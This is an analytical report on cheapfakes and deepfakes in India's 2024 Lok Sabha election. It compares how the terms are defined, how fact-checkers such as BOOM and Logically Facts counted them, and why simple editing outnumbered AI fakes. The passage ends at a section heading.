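# Cheapfakes and deepfakes in India's 2024 general election

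## What counts as a cheapfake or a deepfake, and what was expected in 2024

India elected the Lok Sabha, the lower house of its parliament, in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June 2024 and counted the votes on 4 June. The Election Commission of India (2024) put the electorate at about 970 million. About 642 million people voted, according to Poynter, an American journalism institute. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, won a third consecutive term at the head of a coalition. Its chief rival was the Indian National Congress, whose most prominent campaigner was Rahul Gandhi. Congress led an opposition alliance that included the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), which then governed Delhi under Arvind Kejriwal.

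Many people expected deepfakes to flood this campaign. A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Fact-checkers mostly found cheapfakes, which are misleading media made without generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in training). Typical examples were old footage with a false caption and clips recut in ordinary editing software. AI-made items were a few per cent or less of what fact-checkers examined. These findings depend on how the two terms are defined, and the people who did the counting did not all use the same definitions.

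Much political material in India spreads on WhatsApp. Before the campaign, the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* (2024) reported that the app had about 400 million users there, more than in any other country. Outsiders cannot see what circulates in its private chats. Kiran Garimella, who researches WhatsApp in India at Rutgers University, said in Context's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024) that the app also has no real moderation, so items keep spreading after fact-checkers have debunked them. Several Indian fact-checkers therefore run tiplines, numbers to which the public can forward suspect items.

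BOOM and the nonprofit Alt News are Indian fact-checking websites, and Logically Facts also published checks throughout the campaign. Shakti was a collective formed for the election. The Delhi media company DataLEADS led it with support from Google, and its partners included BOOM and other fact-checkers, according to Google's *Partnering with news publishers and fact checkers to tackle misinformation*. More than 300 journalists from about 50 newsrooms took part. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit had a narrower job and took only audio and video that people suspected of being AI-made, not still images. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an association of Indian fact-checkers, opened the unit's WhatsApp tipline with Meta on 25 March 2024, according to MediaNews4U's *MCA and Meta partner to unveil WhatsApp Tipline to curb Deepfakes* (2024).

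### The forecasts

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years. A World Economic Forum (2024) article on the report attributed the ranking mainly to fear that malicious users of AI would flood information systems with falsehoods.

India also appeared at the top of a second ranking in the report, based on a survey of business leaders, more than 11,000 of them worldwide according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. They chose the five risks they thought would most threaten their own country in the next two years. Misinformation came first in India, sixth in the United States, eleventh in Britain and eighteenth in Indonesia. The Reuters Institute took this to mean that India faced a higher risk than any other country, but the survey ranked executives' worries within each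 country, not countries against each other. The misinformation category also covered false content of every kind, not just AI-generated content. In the report's separate global survey of experts, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 29th over the same two years.

In *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones* (Rebelo, 2024), Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur whose department built a deepfake detector called Itisaar, said his team had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes, but far fewer arrived. Digvijay Singh, co-founder of the detection company Contrails AI, had anticipated a "tsunami". Both men build detectors, and both were looking back at the end of May. Vatsa's figure covered only his own team's expected workload, and the interview does not include the basis for it. It is good evidence of what specialists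 expected, but a poor benchmark for the number of fakes in circulation.

Politicians had warned of deepfakes earlier. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, said at the start of the year that India had "woken up earlier" than other countries to deepfakes because so many of its people are online. Modi warned of them at a BJP gathering in November 2023, citing a video that appeared to show him dancing the garba, a folk dance from Gujarat. BOOM checked the video and found that it was unedited footage of a Modi lookalike, Vikas Mahante, at a Diwali event in Britain (Chowdhury, 2024, *The Problem With Wrongly Labelling Real Or Edited Videos As 'Deepfakes'*).

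### Where the two words come from

Amateur face swaps made with AI first drew wide notice in November 2017, according to the published summary of *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (Paris and Donovan, 2019), and the news media then spread the name "deepfake". Paris and Donovan coined "cheap fake" to make the point that successful deception had never needed advanced technology. They defined a deepfake as a video altered through machine learning to "hybridize or generate human bodies and faces", and a cheap fake as an audiovisual manipulation made with cheaper, more accessible software, or with none at all. Their examples of cheap fakes include Photoshop, lookalikes, slowed or sped-up footage, and real footage in a false context. Britt Paris later added clipping in Associations Now (2020). Modi's garba video is a cheapfake on this definition, even though the footage was unaltered.

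The definition of a cheapfake rests on two criteria, cheap tools and the absence of machine learning. In 2019 these went together, but by 2024 AI tools could be cheap too. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who makes synthetic video for hire, told Rebelo that cloning the voices of ten people would cost less than five dollars. A voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, is therefore a cheapfake by price but a deepfake by its use of AI.

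"Deepfake" also lacks a settled definition. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* uses it as another name for synthetic media, meaning any video, audio or image that machine learning has created or altered. CNTI's *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes* limits the term to synthetic media that convincingly shows real people saying or doing things they never did. A Tech Policy Press analysis of the 2024 US presidential race compared newer tools with traditional editing within a single category of "deepfakes", which seems to include items made without AI. Academic usage seems just as unsettled. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) sorted the definitions in 826 publications along several dimensions, including whether the maker intends to deceive.

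### The Deepfakes Analysis Unit's four labels

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit had to sort what its tipline received, and it published four definitions for the purpose:

- AI-generated content is video or audio made with AI that shows an event, a person or an encounter that never occurred, or that alters reality. It "may or may not mislead people".
- Manipulated or altered media is video or audio that someone has changed, with simple software or with AI, to build a false or potentially misleading story. Wrongly labelled images and videos belong here too.
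- A deepfake is synthetic media containing a fiction about a person, who may be living, dead or invented. The usual examples are face swaps and voice clones that have someone doing or saying what they did not.
- A cheapfake is video or audio made or changed with less sophisticated tools, for instance by slowing, speeding, reassembling or re-contextualising footage. In some cases it can involve "limited use of A.I."

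These definitions overlap a good deal. Most cheapfakes are also manipulated media, and a clip that uses a little AI could be a cheapfake or a deepfake, depending on how much AI counts as "limited". The unit calls them living definitions and expects to revise them.

Pamposh Raina, who heads the unit, wrote in *Year of elections* (2024) that AI-generated content is not always a deepfake, because it may not mislead or harm anyone and the person it shows may have agreed to it. In March 2024, for example, AAP officials cloned Kejriwal's voice to deliver a message he had supposedly written in custody, presumably with his consent. By Raina's reasoning, the clone is AI-generated content but not a deepfake. However, the unit's published definition of a deepfake does not mention harm or consent, so it could cover the clone if read literally.

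The distinction is sensible, since a party leader's authorised message differs from a forgery of one, but it is hard to apply from the recording alone. The unit runs a suspect item through several detection tools, and if at least three indicate AI, it asks outside forensic experts for an analysis. That procedure can establish that a voice is synthetic, but the analyst has to find out some other way whether the speaker agreed to it.

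### Testing the definitions on real clips

The best-known fake of the campaign was a 17-second clip from late April 2024 in which Home Minister Amit Shah seemed to promise to end reservations. These are quotas in education and public employment for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, groups that have long suffered caste and social discrimination. Congress had alleged that the BJP would end the quotas if it won more than 400 seats, and Shah had denied it. The official X account of Congress in the state of Telangana shared the clip (Alt News, 2024), and so did the party's Jharkhand branch.

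The fact-checkers used a television channel's logo in the corner to trace the clip to a speech Shah gave in Chevella, Telangana, on 23 April 2023. In it, he promised to abolish the state's reservation for Muslims, which he called unconstitutional, and said the right belonged to Telangana's Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. BOOM (2024) found that someone had cut the reference to Muslims and inserted the names of the other groups from Shah's next sentence. BOOM found no AI in the clip, and every word was in Shah's own voice.

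The BJP nevertheless called the video a deepfake. In its complaint to the Election Commission, the party referred to a "deep fake and morphed" video, according to Deccan Chronicle's *BJP urges EC to take action against Cong*. The Tribune reported that Modi told a rally in Satara that opponents were using artificial intelligence to doctor the voices of BJP leaders, including Shah's and his own. Chowdhury lists the Indian Express, Times Now, Republic and DNA among the outlets that repeated the deepfake label.

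The "deepfake" label also spread beyond news coverage. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, a database built from press reports, lists the episode as an "AI incident" under the heading *Congress Accused of Using Deepfake for Political Propaganda* (2024). The explanation there, which is marked as AI-generated, is that deepfakes are products of AI and the reports describe a deepfake, so AI caused harm. For one story that mentioned only a "doctored" video, the explanation was that doctoring "implies the use of AI or similar technology". Counts of AI incidents based on that database will therefore include a spliced video.

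Prateek Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, told Chowdhury that some people misuse the word "deepfake" because they don't know how a deepfake differs from an edited clip, while others use it to dismiss evidence. The BJP was right that the Shah clip was false but wrong to call it a deepfake. The head of the party's IT cell also called an interview with the BJP candidate Dinesh Lal Yadav a deepfake, although the interview was authentic.

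An even simpler edit, which mostly just deleted words, was made to a speech by Rahul Gandhi. At a rally in Kanpur on 10 May, he said that Modi would not be prime minister after 4 June and that his own alliance would not get one seat less than 50 in Uttar Pradesh. *Edited video shared as Rahul Gandhi accepting Narendra Modi will win* (Adhikari, 2024) describes the 56-second version that circulated, in which Gandhi appears to predict that Modi will stay and that the alliance will not win a single seat. Alphonso (2024), in *Video Of Rahul Gandhi Saying PM Modi Will Return To Power*, noted the jump cuts and ran the clip through Contrails AI's detector, which found no AI manipulation and showed in the sound wave where the Hindi word "nahi" ("not") had been cut.

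Another Gandhi video, from the week before voting began, is harder to classify. It combined real footage of him filing his nomination papers in Wayanad, Kerala, with a cloned voice announcing his resignation from Congress. Logically Facts (2024) describe a genuine 2018 video of Mohan Bhagwat, head of the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS, praising Congress's part in the independence movement. Users passed it off as a comment on the 2024 election. This is out-of-context media, in which an unaltered recording is shared with a false claim about it.

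The table applies each definition to these clips. The placements under Paris and Donovan apply their 2019 wording to clips made later, and the unit's column follows its published wording except where Raina is named.

| Clip | Paris and Donovan | Deepfakes Analysis Unit | Indian fact-checkers | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah on reservations | Cheap fake | Cheapfake, also manipulated | Edited video (BOOM, Alt News, Logically Facts) | None |
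| Gandhi without "nahi" | Cheap fake | Cheapfake, also manipulated | Edited video (BOOM, Logically Facts) | None |
| Gandhi's "resignation" | Unclear: no generated face or body | Cheapfake in Raina's usage; the deepfake wording also fits | Deepfake (BOOM); AI-generated (Logically Facts) | Voice only |
| Bhagwat, 2018 | Cheap fake | Cheapfake, also manipulated | Old footage (Logically Facts) | None |

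Fact-checkers disagree only about how to classify cloned voices. Raina wrote that the unit saw "fewer deepfakes" during the election and many cheapfakes that used AI voices but no generative AI in the pictures. BOOM's newsletter on deepfakes listed five "election-related deepfakes", four of which were videos with the cloned voices of Gandhi, the Congress politician Kamal Nath and the actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh. Most of these would probably count as cheapfakes in Raina's usage. BOOM's test for the Shah clip, whether AI had created or altered the recording, is easier to use consistently, and by that test a cloned voice over real pictures is a deepfake. The unit's finding of "fewer deepfakes" therefore cannot be taken to mean that little AI was used.

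The number of cheapfakes also depends on whether old footage is counted, even when people agree on which items used AI. Logically Facts defines cheapfakes as simple manipulated media made by "basic editing or mislabelling", which would cover the Bhagwat video, but then lists edited videos and old footage alongside cheapfakes as if they were separate kinds.

Until April 2024, Meta's rule on manipulated video covered only clips created or altered with AI to make a person appear to say something they had not said. On its face, the rule covered Gandhi's cloned resignation but not the Shah splice, though both falsified a politician's words. Meta's Oversight Board judged the rule too narrow, and the company agreed. During the election, fact-checkers working with Meta could choose among six ratings, including Altered and Missing Context, which describe what is wrong with an item regardless of the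 tool used to make it. The results were uneven. For example, Context found a recut video, labelled Partly False, in which Modi seemed to ask for votes for a rival party.

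## What fact-checkers and researchers counted, and how far the counts can be trusted

### The fact-checkers' own tallies

On the eve of the vote count, BOOM published a tally of its 258 election fact-checks in English, Hindi and Bangla from 1 March to 31 May (Jacob, 2024, *2024 Elections Report*). In 111 (43%), the false item was an old or unrelated video or image that users had passed off as recent. Another 53 (21%) dealt with manipulated media, such as cropped videos and morphed photographs. Only 12 (just under 5%) involved AI, of which nine were voice clones and three were deepfakes.

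One of the three deepfakes appeared to show Asaduddin Owaisi, who leads the party AIMIM, reciting a Hindu hymn. In the original speech he was talking about beef exports. The recycled material was often very old. A video of a man emptying paper slips from a voting machine circulated as proof that BJP workers were rigging the vote in Manipur. BOOM had debunked the same video in December 2022, when it was said to show rigging in Gujarat.

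Logically Facts counted 224 fact-checks from 1 February to 4 June, excluding those on the state elections in Andhra Pradesh and Odisha. Of these, 97 (43%) covered old or unrelated media. Another 72 (32%) covered fabricated or edited posts: 42 videos, 29 images and one audio recording. Eight (just under 4%) covered AI-generated content.

The two sites differed on much else. Logically Facts put 42 fact-checks under communal and religious narratives, while Jacob found communal content in 10. Modi was the most frequent target in the Logically Facts count, with 38 claims to Gandhi's 26, but Gandhi led BOOM's, with 18 to 17. The counts evidently depend heavily on what editors choose to check and how they label it, so it is somewhat reassuring that the two sites found the same share for old media and nearly the same share for AI.

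BOOM's and Logically Facts' lists of AI items overlap, though. Both include clips of Gandhi, Kamal Nath, Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh, and a fake news bulletin predicting a win for AAP. Probably at least five of Logically Facts' eight AI items were also among BOOM's twelve. The overlap could mean that few deceptive AI clips went viral, or that both sites found the same conspicuous ones and missed the rest.

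The Shakti collective's total is far larger, at over 6,600 fact-checks in three months. Syed Nazakat, the founder of DataLEADS, gave this figure in an interview with Nyariki (2024), *How India's Shakti project fact-checked the largest election in history at scale*. He also said that images or videos made up 86% of the content Shakti checked, and AI-generated material 2%. Applied to the whole total, 2% would be about 130 fact-checks.

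However, the 6,600 must include some falsehoods more than once, because fact-checkers uploaded their stories to a shared repository and other newsrooms translated and republished them without doing their own investigation. Nazakat did not say whether the 2% was a share of published versions or of original checks. The two percentages would differ if newsrooms republished some kinds of story more often than others.

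BOOM was a Shakti partner, so Shakti's total probably includes some of BOOM's 258 fact-checks. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024) repeats the 2% figure, but the Forum prepared that analysis with DataLEADS, so it adds no independent support.

### How the definitions change the ratio

The ratio of cheapfakes to deepfakes in BOOM's figures depends on how each is defined. Comparing the 53 manipulated items with all 12 AI items gives about 4 to 1. Counting the nine voice clones as cheapfakes, roughly as Raina does for real footage with a cloned voice, gives 62 to 3, or about 21 to 1. Paris and Donovan also count old and unrelated media as cheapfakes, and including those raises the ratio further.

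| Counted as cheapfakes | Cheapfakes | Remaining AI items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated media | 53 | 12 | about 4 to 1 |
| Manipulated media and voice clones | 62 | 3 | about 21 to 1 |
| Manipulated and old media | 164 | 12 | about 14 to 1 |
| Manipulated and old media, and voice clones | 173 | 3 | about 58 to 1 |

The same fact-checks thus support ratios between 4 to 1 and 58 to 1. The higher ratios also rest on only three deepfakes, so two more would lower the 21 to 1 ratio to about 12 to 1.

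BOOM's categories may overlap too. Jacob describes the Shah clip as a doctored old video, so it could belong to either of the two largest groups. Some categories describe a technique and others a subject, such as voting machines, and at least seven of the false claims about voting machines were old ones. Adding the categories together could therefore count some items twice, and the listed ones do not add up to 258. The share of fact-checks involving AI, 12 out of 258, is safer to quote than any of the ratios.

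### Evidence from outside the fact-checks

Mayank Vatsa told Rebelo that his laboratory in Jodhpur had processed about 800 to 1,000 deepfakes over three months, at most 2% of the workload his team had expected. These were items that reached a detection laboratory, not published fact-checks, and Vatsa did not say how many were political, deceptive or duplicates. Even so, 800 is more than 60 times BOOM's count of twelve, so BOOM's number is clearly not an estimate of how many AI fakes existed.

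Pratik Sinha of Alt News told Context that his organisation had "hardly seen any deepfake videos that spread misinformation", which is an impression rather than a count.

Fact-checkers begin with items that someone has noticed or reported, whereas Garimella, in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, began with what people had on their phones. About 400 WhatsApp users in three villages in northern and central India donated data from more than 1,000 groups, containing over a million pieces of content. Garimella selected the roughly 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times", and the researchers checked them by hand for generative AI.

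The researchers found fewer than a dozen AI-made items, under 0.6% of the sample. Some were deceptive, such as images of a futuristic railway station that users claimed was the new one in Ayodhya. Others, including an inspirational video, depictions of muscular Hindu gods and a meme about Mahatma Gandhi, were not meant to deceive, so deceptive AI items made up an even smaller share.

The study's main weakness is that the items circulated between August and October 2023, about six months before voting began, so it gives a baseline for the campaign but cannot measure the campaign itself. It also used a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could reach and who agreed to take part, so the participants do not represent Indian WhatsApp users, or even rural ones. The focus on viral items leaves out messages tailored to a small group, as Garimella acknowledges.

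The preprint is also inconsistent about whether the researchers examined audio. Its introduction lists audio among the formats covered, but its limitations section mentions a manual search of only images and videos. This matters because nine of BOOM's twelve AI items were voice clones.

During the election, Garimella told Context in an interview that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated. The figure had no published sample behind it. It also seems to refer to all content, whereas BOOM's 5% is a share of false or misleading items, so both could be right. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites an estimate by Garimella and Eckles that up to 13% of images in large public WhatsApp groups were false or misleading during the 2019 election. If 13% of all content in 2024 was misleading, and every AI-generated item was part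 of it, then the AI-generated 1% would make up about 8% of the misleading content.

Some projects logged only uses of AI. Rest of World, a nonprofit publication that covers technology outside the West, launched a tracker of AI in elections on 16 April 2024. Its contributors and readers sent in examples, and its journalists checked them with detection tools, outside researchers and local fact-checkers, according to GIJN's *How Rest of World Tracks AI Use in 2024 Elections* (2024). According to Coda Story's summary, Rest of World's reporting on India found something closer to trolling than to outright deception. BOOM reached much the same conclusion at the end of May in its newsletter, *Pile Of Political Deepfake Trash* (2024).

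*India*, from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), reports 62 separate AI-related cases in an analysis of 1,536 news articles from January to June 2024. Dividing one number by the other would not give the share of fakes made with AI, because many articles can cover one case and the analysis included useful applications such as translation as well as deception. Neither this analysis nor the Rest of World tracker counted cheapfakes, so they cannot show whether cheapfakes or deepfakes were more common.

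Interviews provide a check that does not depend on detection software. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 people in India in June 2024. Some were fact-checkers, journalists and lawyers, and others were political consultants, influencers and technologists who produced content themselves and would know about AI fakes that nobody had caught. The study found that deceptive, hostile portrayals of candidates were infrequent compared with other uses of AI. Daepp and colleagues use "deepfake" only for AI portrayals that are both derogatory and hidden, which is narrower than the usual sense but covers the sort of fake that people had feared. However, the researchers found their interviewees partly through personal recommendations, and a consultant who had forged a rival's speech would have good reason not to admit it.

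### What the counts could have missed

Calling 2024 the deepfake election that wasn't is fair if fact-checks are a reasonable sample of the fakes in circulation, but they are not a random sample. Logically Facts warned in a note to its tally that the data were not comprehensive and that its editorial criteria might distort the trends. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024), a study of fact-checking outside India, reports that fact-checkers covered fewer than half of the prominent misinformation narratives in an election.

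Patchy coverage would make the AI share too low only if fact-checkers skipped AI fakes more often than other fakes. They may have, since old footage is fairly easy to disprove once someone finds the original. But AI fakes also drew a lot of attention, which may well have raised their share of the fact-checks. Shakti had support from synthetic media experts at the Indian Institutes of Technology, according to GIJN's *Lessons Learned from the Fact-Checking Collective That Covered India's National Elections* (2024), and Sinha complained that social media companies had put their money and resources into debunking deepfakes. Nilesh Christopher, a journalist who covered AI in the campaign, told New Lines Magazine, in *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* (2024), that he thought fact-checkers had reached a verdict on every disputed item within about two days.

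Fact-check tallies understate how much AI content the campaign contained because they miss some satire. Archis Chowdhury of BOOM told New Lines Magazine that people widely used crude deepfake tools for satire and mostly shared it without an AI label. Rebelo found that pages linked to the BJP had posted AI videos mocking the party's rivals, and that unclear platform rules let these videos escape fact-checking. It is less certain how much the tallies understate deception, because that depends on how many viewers took the satire for real.

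The Deepfakes Analysis Unit's tipline offers the best test of whether editors were overlooking AI fakes. It took only suspected AI, so its intake should have leaned heavily towards AI fakes, especially if editors were missing many of them. Raina said the unit reviewed hundreds of unique files, most of them videos. Yet she told Context that simple methods accounted for most of the manipulation in the flagged content, although some items had an AI element. Context corrected its account of her comments on 3 June.

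Raina gave no percentage, however, and the public's suspicions also filter what reaches such a tipline. People forward a clip because something about it looks or sounds wrong, so they may never send in a convincing fake. The tipline also excluded still images, which made up 29 of the 72 fabricated or edited posts in the Logically Facts count.

The tipline's experience is also a reason to be cautious about surveys. Outlook India's *Deepfakes Take Center Stage In India's Elections* cites research by McAfee, a security software company, in which about 22% of participants said they had seen a political deepfake that they first believed was authentic. That does not contradict a 4% or 5% share of fact-checks, since one popular fake can fool many people. But if tipline users often suspected AI in clips that contained none, some of McAfee's participants probably did the same.

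Each falsehood also counts once in the tallies, however many people saw it. One X post with a cloned phone call between the AAP politician Swati Maliwal and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee had over 91,600 views when Rebelo reported on it. Context found a cheapfake of the Congress president, Mallikarjun Kharge, with 43,000 views on X. The AI fake had about twice as many views, but two posts can't establish which kind usually reached more people.

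Audiences on WhatsApp are even harder to measure. Garimella told Context that 40% of the viral content people were forwarding had already been fact-checked, often many times. An item that keeps recirculating may reach far more people than its place in a tally suggests. The fact-check counts therefore can't show whether AI content made up more or less than 5% of what voters saw.

Fact-checkers saw less of the short video in circulation than of the text and images. Daepp and colleagues found that few of the fact-checkers and other monitors they interviewed were active on short-video platforms. Most video platforms also lack a reverse search tool, which would let a fact-checker trace a clip to its source. These gaps would hide both cheapfakes and AI fakes, so they make the totals too low without clearly changing the balance between the two.

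Sound is a more serious problem because the difficulty mainly affects AI fakes. A fact-checker can expose a spliced speech by finding the original recording and comparing the two, but a cloned voice may have no original, so the verdict depends more on detection tools. Raina warned that these tools can perform poorly on AI speech, especially when it is mixed with music or background noise. Outlook India pointed out that forwarding through messaging apps also lowers a file's quality, which makes flaws harder to notice. BOOM identified the Maliwal call as synthetic using two separate tools, but that recording was well known and an obvious candidate for testing.

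Based on BOOM's figures, AI fakes could have been as common as edited ones only if fact-checkers were more than four times as likely to catch an edited item as an AI one. For AI fakes to have been as common as edited and old media combined, fact-checkers would have to have been nearly fourteen times as likely to catch those items. A gap that large is hard to believe for video, given how many people were looking for deepfakes, but easier to imagine for short voice recordings in private WhatsApp groups.

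## Why simple editing dominated, and what AI was used for

Even if fact-checkers missed many voice recordings, edited and recycled material was far more common than AI material. People who followed the campaign closely gave different reasons for this. Some blamed weak AI tools, while others said simple fakes worked well enough. Others thought that reaching an audience was harder than making content, or that creators feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations. These explanations can all be true, and each covers a different part of the pattern.

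### Weak tools in Indian languages

Mayank Vatsa, whose laboratory received few deepfakes, told Rebelo that most work on generating them was Western and focused on English. Training models for Hindi or other local languages took money and dedicated teams that not everyone had. He thought this had held back polished video with lip-synced synthetic speech in local languages. DataLEADS took a similar view in its analysis with the Forum on Information and Democracy, adding that a convincing fake also has to get regional accents and cultural detail right. It said deepfake generation in India hardly extended beyond English and Hindi.

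Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who had put the price of ten cloned voices at under five dollars, made it sound much easier. He told Rebelo that a ten-year-old could clone a voice or fake a phone call, and that a face swap took less than three minutes and required one photograph and a target video.

Vatsa and Jadoun were mostly talking about different products, and Jadoun himself had trouble with the one that was harder to make. WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024) describes his demonstration of an automated call in which a cloned politician answers a voter's questions. The clone replied late, mispronounced words in an anglicised accent and at one point repeated the same phrase whatever the caller asked.

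Short recorded messages worked far better. The company iToConnect told WIRED that it had delivered 20 million AI calls in Telugu, each about 30 seconds long, for 15 politicians before state elections in 2023. It made another 25 million calls in Telangana and Andhra Pradesh in the two weeks before the general election. This account comes from a company selling the service, but it suggests that usable tools were not limited to English and Hindi. Calls of this length could also carry a false claim, since the Amit Shah clip lasted 17 seconds.

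Weak tools therefore explain why there was so little lip-synced video, and are consistent with BOOM's finding that most of its AI items were voice clones. But they don't explain why voice clones were so much rarer than edited clips.

### A false caption was often enough

Pratik Sinha of Alt News told Context that people recognise a digitally resurrected leader as propaganda but are more likely to believe a mislabelled clip or one cut out of context. This is probably because the face and voice are real and only the caption is false or a word is missing, so nothing looks or sounds wrong. Genuine footage with a cloned voice has part of the same advantage, because the images are real.

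According to Daepp and colleagues, forgers could often already get photorealistic results with cheapfake methods. Garimella argues that persuasion depends more on whether a message fits what its audience already believes than on how it was made. His WhatsApp sample contained an AI image of the Israeli army in Gaza, but much of the other material about that war was out-of-context media, such as pictures from Syria.

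None of them measured belief, for instance by showing voters an edited version and an AI version of the same claim. But the argument requires only that simple fakes be as convincing as AI ones. If they are, someone who has been recaptioning old videos for years has little reason to take up voice cloning, even at fifty cents a voice. This is probably the best available explanation for the high ratio of cheapfakes to deepfakes.

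### Reach was scarcer than content

Garimella argues that the BJP did not need AI because it had spent over a decade building a network of IT cells that produced content by hand and spread it on WhatsApp. The party ran at least 5 million WhatsApp groups, according to a Rest of World investigation summarised in Tech Policy Press's *Dispatches on Tech and Democracy* (2024). In Mandi, a small town in northern India, Rest of World found more than 142 groups in the communities the BJP had created. Volunteers ran the groups, each for voters in a particular neighbourhood or profession.

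WhatsApp has deliberately made it harder to spread messages widely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a limit of five chats per forward from January 2019, and of one chat at a time from April 2020 for messages that users had already forwarded many times. A party with many volunteers can work around such limits more easily than a forger working alone.

Rebelo found that a Facebook page called West Delhi Welfare Society had spent about 4,500 to 5,000 rupees ($55 to $60) promoting each of two fake news bulletins from Delhi. At Jadoun's prices, cloning the newsreader's voice would have cost only about 50 cents.

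It also mattered who shared a fake. The two original posts of Rahul Gandhi's cloned resignation drew only about 12,000 views between them, despite heavy press coverage, according to the security company Nisos' *What India's Elections Can Teach Us About AI* (2024). By contrast, AI clips of the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh had more than half a million views, according to a Reuters report cited in The Week's *What do Bollywood deepfakes mean for global democracy?*. WIRED reported that official Congress accounts had shared clones of Bollywood celebrities. The comparison is only suggestive, because film stars attract viewers whoever posts them.

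The difficulty of reaching people explains why cheap AI tools did not bring a flood of effective propaganda. It can't explain the ratio of cheapfakes to deepfakes, because a cloned voice spreads through WhatsApp groups as easily as an old photograph. Garimella also suggests that AI could give new parties an edge, but this is hard to reconcile with his argument, since a new party has no network for distributing its content.

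### Legal and reputational risk

Daepp and colleagues put more weight on social costs than on the technical limits and saturated demand that other researchers, including Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had stressed. They interviewed 37 people in India, and 35 in Taiwan around its January 2024 election. The Indian fieldwork took place in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai from 3 to 21 June, just after the campaign ended. All the evidence from people who made content comes from India. Most participants were experts or members of an elite, and the study provides little evidence about ordinary party workers.

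Several of the Indian creators said they feared the law. An influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest, and the founder of a marketing firm posted less AI content for fear of legal retribution. Others worried about their livelihoods. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a successful Instagram page and a marketing firm, said the industry was so small that nobody would hire him again if he did something shady.

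Jadoun told the researchers he had stopped making deepfakes for a time after a viral clip showing the actress Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body caused a scandal in November 2023. He later took political clients and put a visible watermark on his work.

The researchers also heard from Indian fact-checkers that use of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, fell when the company began charging $1 a month. They attribute this to users' reluctance to be identified through a payment account, rather than to the price. That is plausible, but some users may have moved to a free service.

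There was demand for forgeries. Jadoun told WIRED he had received more than 250 messages asking for unauthorised deepfakes, while New Lines Magazine reported that he had turned down 50 to 70 unsavoury requests. The two figures may measure different things. He told Rebelo that parties did not need companies like his for unethical work, because they could do it themselves or find someone else.

Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that fear of exposure does little to restrain someone posting from a disposable account, and a forger who runs an open-source model on a private computer leaves no payment record. Simple editing also carried legal risk. Police arrested two people, one from AAP and one from Congress, over the edited Amit Shah clip, according to *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India* (Shukla, 2024). Legal risk can explain why professionals avoided deceptive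 AI, but it explains the preference for simple editing only if creators thought AI would bring more trouble than a splice. They may well have drawn that conclusion from the Mandanna scandal.

Prateek Waghre (2026), in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, attributes the low use of synthetic media in 2024 to technological limits and, to some extent, limited capacity, and doubts that restraint had much to do with it. He points out that no party made the public commitment against deceptive synthetic media that 15 organisations and more than 200 individuals had asked for in February 2024. In November 2024, on the eve of voting in the state of Maharashtra, the BJP's official account posted what it called leaked conversations implicating a rival politician and others in a scam. Analyses by BOOM and Logically Facts indicate that at least three of the clips were AI-generated. Waghre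 found no public evidence that the Election Commission had acted, and the posts were still up in January 2026.

The Maharashtra case is strong evidence against the idea that identifiable actors hold back. Daepp and colleagues' best evidence comes from freelancers and influencers, who can lose work or be jailed. The people who run a governing party's official account face much less risk of either.

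### Obvious or hidden, promotional or derogatory

The fear of consequences also affected how AI content looked. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, told Daepp and colleagues that his team made an AI image of a candidate look cartoonish so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph. He said the message still got across because the people who understood it did not care whether the picture was real.

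Daepp and colleagues classify AI portrayals by whether the AI use is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promotes or denigrates the candidate. The table's deepfake example comes from Rebelo's reporting, and the other examples come from the study.

| Type | Use of AI | Portrayal | Indian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft fake | Obvious | Promotional | Modi's likeness on a dancing rapper |
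| Auth fake | Hidden | Promotional | A candidate's speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's authorisation |
| Deep roast | Obvious | Derogatory | Two opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure |
| Deepfake | Hidden | Derogatory | A fake phone call used against Arvind Kejriwal |

Their narrow use of "deepfake" separates attacks from jokes and authorised messages. That makes sense for people designing defences, but it leaves out some plain deception. The Delhi bulletins used cloned newsreaders to show Mahabal Mishra, AAP's candidate in West Delhi, ahead in opinion polls. They hid the use of AI, but they are not deepfakes under this scheme because they promoted a candidate instead of attacking one. They are not clearly auth fakes either, since there is no evidence that Mishra authorised them.

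*Did News24 predict Lok Sabha win for INDIA bloc in Delhi?* (Soham Shah, 2024) describes a similar clip that combined AI audio and fabricated graphics with footage of a real anchor. The number of deepfakes, as Daepp and colleagues use the term, could therefore be low even if there were more AI-made lies.

### The AI content that circulated

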